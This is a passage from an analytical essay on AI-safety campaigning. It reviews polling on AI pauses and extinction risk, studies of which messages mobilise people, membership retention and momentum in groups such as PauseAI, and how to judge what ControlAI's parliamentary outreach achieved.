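| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
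| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov, for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow AI development or stop it | A preference for slowing, with very few for stopping |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

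Chance alone doesn't explain the 20-point gap between 68% and 48%, since the margins of error were 2.2 percentage points for Politico, 2.5 for CBS and 2.9 for AP-NORC. The order of the polls doesn't suggest that opinion cooled after the resignation, either. Common Dreams reported the 68% figure one day after the resignation, so most or all of the interviews must have taken place before it.

Support was 48% for the pause in Politico's poll and 68% for the bill in Data for Progress's. Part of that 20-point gap comes from people who didn't choose a side, who made up 22% of Politico's sample but only about 7% of Data for Progress's. Among those who did choose, 61% favoured the pause (48 ÷ 79) and 73% favoured the bill (68 ÷ 93), which narrows the gap to 12 points.

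The proposals also differed. The bill's pause would end once a new regulator had set rules, which may reassure people who like AI but want it supervised. Politico's question named no end point, and it mentioned AI's benefits, which gave respondents a reason to say no. Data for Progress combined two measures in one question, so we can't tell from the 68% how many people would support the superintelligence ban alone. It also polled likely voters, while the other three polled all adults.

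CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gave respondents a middle option, and its headline says that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Someone with that view could also have supported the bill, chosen Politico's pause over carrying on, and told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The four results are therefore compatible. The safest conclusion is that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the results are weaker evidence for any particular way of slowing it.

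Press reports sometimes changed the wording again. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised Politico's question about a pause as support for "slowing AI development". The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) said 31% wanted development to continue "unabated", but the question didn't mention leaving companies unregulated, so a respondent could choose that answer and still want strict safety tests.

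Even a "not sure" option can create a false trend. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, found that 57% of 6,594 people thought AI was advancing too fast, while 15% said they were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the figure to 67%, slightly above the 64% AP-NORC found six months later. Comparing the original 57% with AP-NORC's 64% would wrongly suggest a seven-point rise.

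The choice of verb can also affect how many people agree with a policy. In an American experiment from 1940, 62% of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them, though the two policies are the same. "Forbid" seems to sound harsher. Campaigns that call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence may therefore get less support than if they asked whether companies should be allowed to build it.

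Some findings may hold even when the wording of the question changes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the same majority preferred binding oversight in each of the survey's framings. The institute is an advocacy group and wrote all the framings, so a version written by opponents would be a better test. The survey's highest figure, 86%, was for a guaranteed off switch, which sounds sensible and requires no sacrifice from the respondent.

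### What 63% seeing a risk means

The Politico poll also asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity:

- 17% said it was almost certain
- 20% saw a significant risk
- 26% saw a moderate risk
- 22% saw a very small risk or none

The first three groups add up to 63%, which many reports rounded to two-thirds. About 15% gave no view. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%).

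The largest of the three groups chose the mildest description, and only 37% saw a significant risk or worse. The answers had no numbers, so "moderate" could mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the result in much stronger terms than the question supports. People can think a risk is real without feeling terrified, as many do about nuclear war.

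Other questions about extinction produced very different numbers.

| What people did | Who | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named AI unprompted among three likely causes of extinction | British adults, 2024 | 9% |
| Said AI was likely to cause extinction | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Saw a significant risk or near certainty | US adults, September 2026 | 37% |
| Saw at least a moderate risk | US adults, September 2026 | 63% |
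| Agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival | Likely voters in three states, 2026 | 60–65% |

The dates and populations differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call the risk moderate, agree that AI could threaten humanity, deny that extinction is likely, and still name climate change first. So a campaign that quotes the 63% and a critic who quotes the 27% may be describing people with the same views.

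### Two studies of what moves people to act

Should a campaign put extinction first in its message? Two studies compared extinction with nearer harms, and in both it came last.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It assigned people at random to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. It also registered its plans beforehand, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives the scores on the lab's index:

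| Harm | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines all participants, whichever harm they read about. The index scores don't measure how many people would act, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% were willing, or that environmental messages would bring seven times as many people to a march.

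The lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, seems to describe the same project. It planned eight groups, with petition signing and joining a campaign among the possible actions. If the final trial also had eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, the signing rates of two groups would need to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The proposal warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

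Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Harm that was already happening and concern for other people also helped. But people who get angry about AI may already have been more inclined to act, so a campaign that makes its audience angrier might not produce more action.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Extinction also did poorly in the British trial, but jobs scored well below the environment there. The best message may depend on the country, the text people read or recent news.

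Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for extinction's poor result. People push away reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, whereas parents can imagine a child coming to harm after talking to a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide.

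The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to count against this argument, because its story of mass death in a nuclear war moved the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is plausible, but it also implies that an extinction message could become more effective if people saw AI systems do serious damage. Both studies took place before the insiders' warnings of September 2026, so they can't show how the public would respond to the same message now.

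The essay compares PauseAI's London march, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The difference in numbers is weak evidence of which message is better, because signing is much easier than marching. The town's residents were also asking for something local officials could grant, while PauseAI wants a treaty between rival powers.

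### The case for talking about extinction

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the best-known argument for the other side in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people who think AI could kill everyone to say so plainly. He argued that listeners take cues from the speaker, so they learn to see the idea as embarrassing if the speaker sounds embarrassed, and are more likely to respond seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem.

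His evidence is mostly from his own conversations and the early response to his book. Officials who agree to meet him, or to read a book with that title, are probably more open to the idea than most. But the two message studies don't really test his claim, because they varied the harm, and his claim is about how confidently people describe it. He also has policy professionals in mind at least as much as the general public, and a blunt warning might work in a private briefing but fail on a leaflet.

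ControlAI's results give him some support. The essay that argues against leading with extinction acknowledges that a three-person team at ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. It also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. This answers the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems.

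Honesty is a separate reason for campaigners to state their main concern. If they care mainly about extinction but talk only about jobs, journalists will eventually notice, and supporters may feel used. A campaign can avoid this by mentioning both, as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does.

The most serious difficulty with leading on nearer harms is that the support may not carry over to a ban on superintelligence. Someone worried about losing a job to AI might prefer a guaranteed job to a ban, and about three-quarters of voters in the three-state poll backed a jobs programme for people laid off because of AI. Someone worried about children might be satisfied once companies keep minors away from companion chatbots. Similarly, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as "two distinct channels" aimed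 at the same technology.

The entrepreneur replies that narrow victories are useful because rules for chatbots can require testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which governments could later extend to the most powerful systems. The essay calls the idea that chatbot rules would carry over in this way its least proven claim. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot flirts with teenagers wouldn't automatically have the power or expertise to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

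A calculation with invented numbers shows why carry-over matters. Suppose a campaign shows a jobs message to 1,000 people and an extinction message to another 1,000.

| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a general petition on AI | 80 | 30 |
| Share of signers who later act for a superintelligence ban | 20% | 70% |
| People who act for the ban | 16 | 21 |

The jobs message gets far more signatures but fewer supporters for the ban. If 40% of its signers went on to support the ban instead of 20%, it would lead by 32 supporters to 21. Neither message study shows which rate is more realistic. A better trial would offer everyone the same petition for a ban, whichever message they had read, and contact them again some months later with a more demanding request. For a campaign that wants general AI regulation, the existing results favour jobs, children or the environment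 over extinction.

### How long a shift in opinion lasts

To find out whether a burst of attention has changed opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question before, during and well after it. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 are an unusually well-documented case, because several organisations were already running regular surveys on race and policing.

Civiqs, an online polling firm that tracked support for Black Lives Matter daily, found that support among voters rose almost as much in the two weeks after Floyd's death as it had in the previous two years. Pew Research Center found that 67% of American adults supported the movement at least somewhat in June 2020, 55% in September, and 51% in 2023. White Americans accounted for most of the early drop. Their support fell from 60% to 45% between June and September, while support among Black Americans stayed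 close to 87%.

Salience also rose and fell. The share of Americans who told Gallup that race relations were the country's most important problem jumped from 4% in May 2020 to 19% in June, the highest since 1968, and declined over the following months. A campaign that polled only in June could have wrongly concluded that it had gained a permanent majority.

National averages can also hide movement in different directions. The political scientists Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman used large weekly surveys to compare attitudes just before and after the protests began. Liberals and people with little racial prejudice quickly became less favourable to the police and saw more discrimination against Black people. Conservatives and more prejudiced people changed little or only briefly. The lasting effect was partly to widen an existing divide, which AI safety campaigners say they most want to avoid.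 AI divides the parties much less so far, but AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

Evidence on how public concern about AI has changed over longer periods is contradictory. The essay on extinction messages cites research by the Seismic Foundation in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach, who works at the same foundation, and his colleagues wrote in late 2025 that such concern had held steady at around 60% in various polls. Differences in question wording could explain the discrepancy. Neither finding suggests that three years of public warnings had steadily increased concern.

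Apart from a Reuters/Ipsos comparison over time, the best-known polls of September 2026 were each taken only once, within three weeks of the resignation. AP-NORC could repeat its question in spring 2027 to see whether the result had lasted. Because each poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, the result would have to move by about four points to be distinguishable from sampling error. A second result of 62% would be consistent with no decline.

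Opinion may last longer when an event keeps affecting people's lives. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with the Supreme Court's decision to end the national right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the decision. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters in the same way.

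## Commitment and momentum: who acts, and who is still there later

Telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast takes a few seconds. Campaigns also count the people who act on that concern, and those actions vary widely in commitment, meaning how much time or money a supporter gives and how much risk they take.

| Action | Rough cost to the supporter | What the count can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
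| Like | A second | People who never learned the demand |
| Petition signature | A minute | Signers who forget about it the same day |
| Email to a representative | A minute with a ready-made text, half an hour without | How many people wrote their own |
| Donation | Money | A few large gifts that make up most of the total |
| Meeting with a representative | Half a day and some nerve | The same few people going every time |
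| March | A day, and often a train fare | How many marchers came last time |
| Regular volunteering | Several hours a week for months | Volunteers who have quietly stopped |

The order is only approximate. A £2 donation takes less effort than a handwritten letter, and going to a march can be easier than meeting an MP in person. Technology also changes how much effort an action takes. PauseAI's tool Activoice lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute, which makes emailing about as easy as signing a petition. This produces more emails, but each one is weaker evidence of the sender's commitment.

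### What a costly action tells a lawmaker

Suppose 1,000 voters in a district want stricter AI rules. The issue could change how 100 of them vote, while the other 900 will vote based on something else. A petition attracts 60 of the first group and 180 of the second, so a quarter of its 240 signers are voters the lawmaker could lose. A Saturday meeting attracts ten of the first group and one of the second, so each attendee is much stronger evidence of a vote at stake than each signature is. The petition still includes six times as many voters from the first group, but the lawmaker can't tell which signers they are.

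The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci applies similar reasoning to whole movements in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). The 1963 March on Washington drew about 250,000 people to the capital after months of work on buses, food and a sound system. Officials could infer that anyone who could organise that could also organise boycotts and voter drives. Today a group can gather a large crowd in a few weeks through social media, so the same turnout is weaker evidence of what the group can do next. Tufekci thinks a big march can still be useful, but that it now tends to come at the start of building a movement, whereas in 1963 it came after years of such work.

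Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested what politicians notice about a protest. They started from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that protesters influence people in power by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Between March and May 2015, 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, each watched two invented television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. The researchers varied the reports at random:

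- Numbers: about 500 people, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, which was more than expected
- Unity: one clear demand, or a mixture in which some marchers called for peace in Syria
- Worthiness: a calm march, or broken shop windows and arrests
- Commitment: no further protest planned, or a second protest within ten days and a third planned for the following week

After each report, the politicians answered questions about how important the issue seemed, how much they agreed with the protesters and whether they would act. The table shows how many points each feature added on scales from 0 to 10.

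| Feature | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

*Statistically significant.*

Commitment had the weakest results, which doesn't fit well with the idea that demanding action impresses politicians most. Its clearest effect was to make politicians somewhat more willing to mention the protest to colleagues. But the experiment tested only a mild form of commitment, a planned third march. It can't show how politicians would respond to hundreds of constituents who turn up every month for a year.

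The result for numbers is also hard to interpret, because the larger crowd was both ten times the size of the smaller one and bigger than expected. A march of 1,000 might impress a politician who expected 100 and disappoint one who expected 5,000. All the effects were small compared with the differences in what politicians already believed. A report with all four features raised agreement from 5.3 to 6.4, while the gap between the politicians most and least inclined to favour asylum seekers was about six points. Opinions on AI are less settled, so protest might move them more, but Wouters and Walgrave didn't test a new issue. Leuschner (2024) points out that very few studies have compared how politicians react to different kinds of protest. In *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, Wouters (2019) argues that much the same features win over ordinary citizens.

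The finding on unity matters for AI campaigns, which often march in coalitions. At the London march of February 2026, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed on many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down, Transformer reported. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK backed Pull the Plug's march in December, where Anews found opponents of local data centres from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. The Belgian experiment suggests that such variety is harmless in itself, since it made no significant difference whether the reports described the marchers as mostly asylum seekers or as a wide mix of people. Mixed demands did reduce the effect, even though one of them was peace in Syria, which Belgian politicians do not oppose.

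### Whether cheap actions lead to costly ones

Many campaigns ask for something small first and something bigger later. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this approach in a classic 1966 experiment, in which they asked Californians to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. About 17% of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed. The usual explanation is that doing a small favour makes people see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

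A small favour can also leave people feeling they have done their part, which critics of online campaigning call slacktivism. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) suspected the effect depends on whether other people see the favour. Just before Remembrance Day in Canada, they offered passers-by a free poppy, the symbol of support for veterans. Some wore it openly, some received it in an envelope, and a control group got nothing. A little further on, someone asked all of them for a donation. Those given the envelope gave more than those who wore the poppy, and the wearers gave little more than the control group.

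The researchers found the same pattern with other small acts of support. They argue that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, so they feel less need to help afterwards, while a private one makes them think about their own values. The gap shrank when people felt their values matched those of the cause. A campaign might therefore get more volunteers by asking supporters to sign something privately than by asking them to add a badge to their profile pictures, though the badge would spread the message further. The two requests in the poppy study came within minutes of each other, so it provides little evidence about whether someone who signs in September will volunteer in January.

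### A million members who rarely gave

Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, followed a real campaign for much longer. Save Darfur, which opposed mass killing in western Sudan, had a group on Causes, a Facebook application for recruiting supporters and raising money. The researchers had complete records of who joined, who recruited whom and who gave what over 989 days from May 2007. By the end, the group had 1,174,612 members, who together had donated $90,776, an average of about eight cents per member.

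The researchers calculated participation rates only for the 1,085,463 people who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone counted had time to act. Of these, 72% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated through the group. Of the roughly 2,600 who did donate, 95% gave only once.

Existing members had recruited 81% of the group, which gives a reproduction number of 0.81, compared with around 0.2 for the Twitter cascades and the marketing campaign discussed earlier. Each person who joined without being recruited accounted for more than five members on average, including themselves. Without the most influential 1% and everyone they recruited, directly or through others, the group would have had 63% fewer members and 47% less money.

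People who joined without an invitation were also more active, and their odds of donating were about 3.6 times those of recruited members. They presumably cared more to begin with, so a campaign couldn't get the same result by dropping its invitations. Members whose recruiter had donated were also much more likely to donate, which may mean that donors set an example or have generous friends.

Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". They compared the group's 0.24% donation rate with rates of 2% to 8% for appeals by post, and noted that Save Darfur raised over $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because charities choose whom to write to, and one of the cited postal studies covered only appeals to previous donors. Members may also have marched, written to Congress or given money elsewhere, which the records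 could not show. Even so, counting all million members as activists would be badly wrong.

Surveys are more favourable to online activity. Shelley Boulianne (2015) pooled 36 studies of social media use and civic or political participation and found that more than 80% of the estimated links were positive, though only about half were statistically significant. A 2020 review by Greijdanus and colleagues found that people who campaign online are generally more likely to protest offline. A seminar paper by Ben Messaoud cites a 2014 study in which political involvement online predicted later action.

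These findings are compatible with the Save Darfur results. People who care about politics tend to both share posts and go to marches, so the two go together even if neither causes the other. Even when donors are ten times as likely as other members of a group to volunteer, almost everyone in the group can still do neither. A petition is probably most useful to a campaign as a way to find the few signers who would do more, provided somebody then contacts them.

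Personal contact seems especially important for demanding actions. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who went to Mississippi for the Freedom Summer voter registration drive of 1964 with people who were accepted but withdrew. Nearly everyone in both groups believed strongly in the cause, so conviction couldn't explain who went. Those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of activism.

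### Momentum and how to measure it

A campaign has momentum if it has more committed supporters after a burst of attention has passed than it had before, however high the numbers peaked during the burst.

Suppose two groups each have 200 people who do something for the campaign every month (all numbers here are invented). In September, a news story leads 5,000 people to sign up with each group, and 1,000 of each group's newcomers take some action that month. The first group phones its newcomers within a week and invites them to a local meeting, while the second adds them to a newsletter.

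| People who acted during the month | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | 200 | 200 |
| September | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| October | 800 | 400 |
| November | 650 | 260 |
| February | 600 | 210 |

By February the first group has tripled and the second has grown by 5%. Both can truthfully say that 5,000 people joined in a month, and if few people unsubscribe, their mailing lists are still about the same size.

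Campaigners call figures like the size of a mailing list vanity metrics, because they look good and almost never fall. Mobilisation Lab, which began as a Greenpeace project on campaigning methods, recommended better measures in *Beyond Vanity Metrics* (2015). One is the number of members returning for action, which counts people who act in a given month and had acted before. The second group's 1,000 new people would not count in September, when they first acted, but those who came back in October would count that month.

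The measure can treat a signature and a day of volunteering alike, so a campaign could raise it by sending out more petitions. Reporting each kind of action separately avoids this. David Karpf, who studies digital campaigning, warns in *Analytic Activism* (2016) that organisations drift towards whatever they measure. He also describes an "analytics floor", a size below which a group has too few supporters to learn much from its data. If twelve people come to a chapter's meeting in May and nine in June, the chapter leader would do better to phone anyone who didn't return than to calculate a retention rate.

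Retention has a large effect on how big a group can become. If a steady number of people join each month and a fixed share of active members drop out, the group stops growing when the two balance:

*active members in the long run = new active members per month ÷ share who leave per month*

A group that gains 200 active members a month and loses 20% of its total each month levels off at 1,000. If it cuts the monthly loss to 5%, it levels off at 4,000 with the same recruitment. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared active and inactive local chapters of national associations. Like other chapters, the most active ones got people to come to events, but they also trained members to take responsibility and lead others. PauseAI has adopted this idea and expects each chapter leader to train the next ones.

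### What PauseAI's numbers show

PauseAI's marches in London are the most visible sign of its growth.

| March | Organiser | Reported turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | From "hundreds" to roughly 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The figure of roughly 1,000 comes from ETV Bharat. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both put the November turnout in the hundreds.

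In spring 2026 PauseAI's British branch said that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months, but called the estimate very rough. It also said that its supporters and Pull the Plug's had come to the February march in equal numbers, so PauseAI's share of the 300 was perhaps 150. The November march doesn't settle whether the growth continued, because the doubling time depends on whether one starts from 300 or 150 and on which November figure one believes.

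| November turnout | Starting from 300 | Starting from 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 21 months | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 3 months |

All four results show growth, but the rate ranges from slow to very fast. The November march came over ten weeks after the Anthropic resignation, so a crowd of 1,000 would be some evidence that the September attention produced more committed supporters. Without a comparable march in August, nobody can say how much of the increase came before the resignation. We also don't know how many of February's marchers came back. Volunteers could estimate this by asking every tenth person whether they had marched before.

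One scenario the British branch hopes for is a march of a million people. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, or nearly six years if each takes seven months. The branch expects an AI disaster to speed this up, so the scenario depends on such an event as well as on steady recruitment.

Outside London, growth is easier to see in the number of groups than in the number of people. By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI worldwide. Its first campaign across several countries, timed for a summit in India, involved 12 national groups and produced thousands of emails and thousands of petition signatures. The French branch, which its leaders consider the strongest, had more than 100 paying members, its own paid staff and ten local groups started since December. That is a small membership for a country of 68 million, but paying every month shows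 more commitment than signing a petition.

PauseAI had little information on retention until 2026. Its leaders say the first Activoice campaign gave them their first real participation figures, and that they were still setting up a database to record who responds to what. They also acknowledge that some local groups collapsed in the early years when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. By the formula above, 200 applicants a month could sustain anything from a few hundred active volunteers to several thousand, depending on how many start work and how long they stay.

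PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 over three years, while the Future of Life Institute spent about $17 million in 2024 alone. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* and the discussions around it, Fournes argues that comparing signature totals mostly shows who has more money and reach. He describes signatures as the visible top layer of support and says PauseAI is building the layer underneath, made up of people who take up the issue themselves and bring in their friends. His objection to the comparison is fair, but this deeper support can be counted too. Until PauseAI publishes how many volunteers are still active after six months, donors have to take much of it on trust.

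Money also affects retention. In mid-2026 PauseAI had funds until October, and a donation was expected to add about two months. Its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes said PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers if the money ran out. It could then lose the organisers who keep new recruits involved, just when a burst of attention had brought in more of them.

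### Pledges that depend on other people

Someone who wouldn't protest outside an office with twelve other people might gladly march with 100,000. A conditional pledge lets that person commit without the risk of being left nearly alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is using this kind of pledge for a proposed march in Washington, D.C., in support of a treaty against superintelligence. The march would go ahead only if 100,000 people pledged to come.

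The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two crowds almost equally willing to protest can produce protests of very different sizes. In one example, each of 100 people will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. But if the person who needed one other needs two instead, nobody follows the first person, and the protest has one participant.

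Before anyone protests, the organisers of the second protest could use conditional pledges to record how many companions each person needs. They would see that if all 100 people came, each would have 99 companions, which is enough for everybody. So a tiny protest doesn't prove that few people are willing to join, and pledges can reveal support that would otherwise stay hidden.

Pledging takes little commitment while the target is far away, however, so an early pledge is more like signing a petition than marching. The Free State Project, a libertarian group, asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, and by 2022 about 6,000 people, or 30%, had moved. Attending a march is far easier than moving house, but some pledgers will always drop out. If 30% of the 100,000 came to Washington, the march would have 30,000 people. That would be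 far larger than any AI protest so far, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted to march with 100,000 others. An organiser who expects half the pledgers to come would need to set the target at twice the crowd they want.

Some campaigners ask AI companies for the same kind of conditional promise. Trazzi, for example, asked DeepMind to halt if its rivals would. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that such hedged demands can rally only a limited number of people. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Conditional demands are probably also harder to get across at a protest.

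### Saying that the movement is winning

Campaigners also claim momentum to create it. In Granovetter's example, if the person who needs two companions believes two others have already joined, a protest of one grows to 100. After the February march, Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that the march would look tiny compared with what came next. PauseAI's next march was at most about three times as big.

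Such claims can also put people off. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in July 2016, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked students whether they planned to go and how many other students they thought would. They then told a random selection of the students how many had said they planned to go. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. That was an established annual march under an increasingly repressive government, so a young movement in London might see the opposite. But campaigners can't assume that saying "everyone is coming" will recruit more people than saying "we need you".

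Fournes's "Crunch Time" post, published about a week after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, combined the two messages. Fournes wrote "We might actually win this thing" and told readers to drop everything else because the opportunity would last days. He asked them to contact journalists and politicians, preferably through existing groups, to join protests and to speak out online. He added that those groups were short of capacity and needed help.

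The urgency is reasonable, because politicians who want a briefing in September may not want one in November. Asking people to work through existing groups also gives them a reason to stay in touch afterwards, which asking them to share a hashtag wouldn't.

Campaigns risk telling supporters too often that the present moment is decisive. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* had already said that people would remember the summer of 2026 as the moment when humanity either rose to the challenge or kept sleepwalking. A volunteer who takes a week off work for the first decisive moment may not do so for the third. Campaigners who believe that superintelligence is close can reply that several moments may be decisive and that waiting for certainty would be worse, but even if they are right, repeated appeals could exhaust the volunteers.

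A campaign's leaders can also mislead themselves by assuming September's level of sign-ups will last, and may then hire staff or book venues for supporters who have already drifted away. They also have a reason to keep volunteers motivated. When asked how PauseAI was telling volunteers about its shortage of money, Fournes said it was being open about the problem but careful not to worry people more than necessary and demotivate them.

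PauseAI's leaders had said before September that newcomers were arriving faster than the organisation as a whole could take them in, though some branches had room. Recruiting more people may therefore not have been its main need. If a thousand more people apply and nobody calls them back for a month, most will probably lose interest, and some may not answer the next appeal.

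## Political effect: what lawmakers do and how much a campaign caused

To measure a campaign's political effect, an evaluator has to find out what changed and then estimate what would have happened without the campaign. Campaigns usually report only what changed, and they often count very different outcomes together.

### From a meeting to an enforced law

| Outcome | What politicians have to do | What can still go wrong |
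| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting | Give up half an hour or so | They may only be polite |
| Signed statement | Lend their names | They may never mention it again |
| Speech | Prepare and talk for a few minutes | Nobody has to respond |
| Bill or amendment | Agree on a text and find sponsors | It may never reach a vote |
| Vote | Take a public side on a specific text | The proposal may lose, or fail in the other chamber |
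| Law | Assemble a majority, usually with the government's consent | Ministers may never write the detailed rules |
| Enforcement | Pay for inspectors and confront companies | A later government may stop |

The early outcomes required very little of politicians. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel told colleagues that Britain should prepare for two types of national emergency, one involving climate and nature and the other AI and data centres. He was speaking in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). A motion calling for a national moratorium on new AI data centres had 20 signatures (UK Parliament, 2026). Such motions let MPs record an opinion, and Parliament almost never debates them.

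### Why credit is hard to assign

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that cause and effect in politics are usually too unclear to judge a single project reliably. Many groups push for the same change at once, opponents adapt to whatever works, and results can take years. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge the organisation instead, by asking whether it has a sensible strategy, adjusts to changing circumstances, and has the respect of others in the field. That takes skilled judgement and a lot of cross-checking, because everyone an evaluator interviews has a reason to exaggerate somebody's role.

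A campaign's apparent success can depend heavily on when it is evaluated. In late 2024 the campaign for California's SB 1047 looked like a failure, because the governor had just vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The first bill may have made the second easier to pass, but a modest transparency law might also have passed in 2025 without it.

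Adding up the credit that groups claim can also give the wrong total. If a law needed all five groups that campaigned for it, each can truthfully say that it would have failed without them, and a funder who adds up their claims will count five laws. If any one of the five could have won alone, none of them can truthfully make that claim.

### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI had no political contacts when it began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement. About three full-time staff did the parliamentary work and held more than 160 meetings, according to an unusually detailed evaluation by lgonza (2026) and a co-author. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

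Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, led many of the early briefings. She approached parliamentarians without an introduction, kept following up, and offered them 45 minutes to ask basic questions. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she explains that she introduced the risk of extinction by showing them the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and letting them read the signatories' names, because a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to assert that risk herself. So the statement was still useful two years after its burst of press coverage. She also disregarded compliments, because politicians are nearly always polite, and asked each one to support the campaign publicly.

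One in three of the first 70 or so did. A year later the rate was about 48.5%, counting only politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. If both figures are right and cover the same kind of meeting, the later briefings must have done much better than the early ones:

- 160 meetings × 48.5% = about 78 signatures
- 70 early meetings × 33% = about 23 signatures
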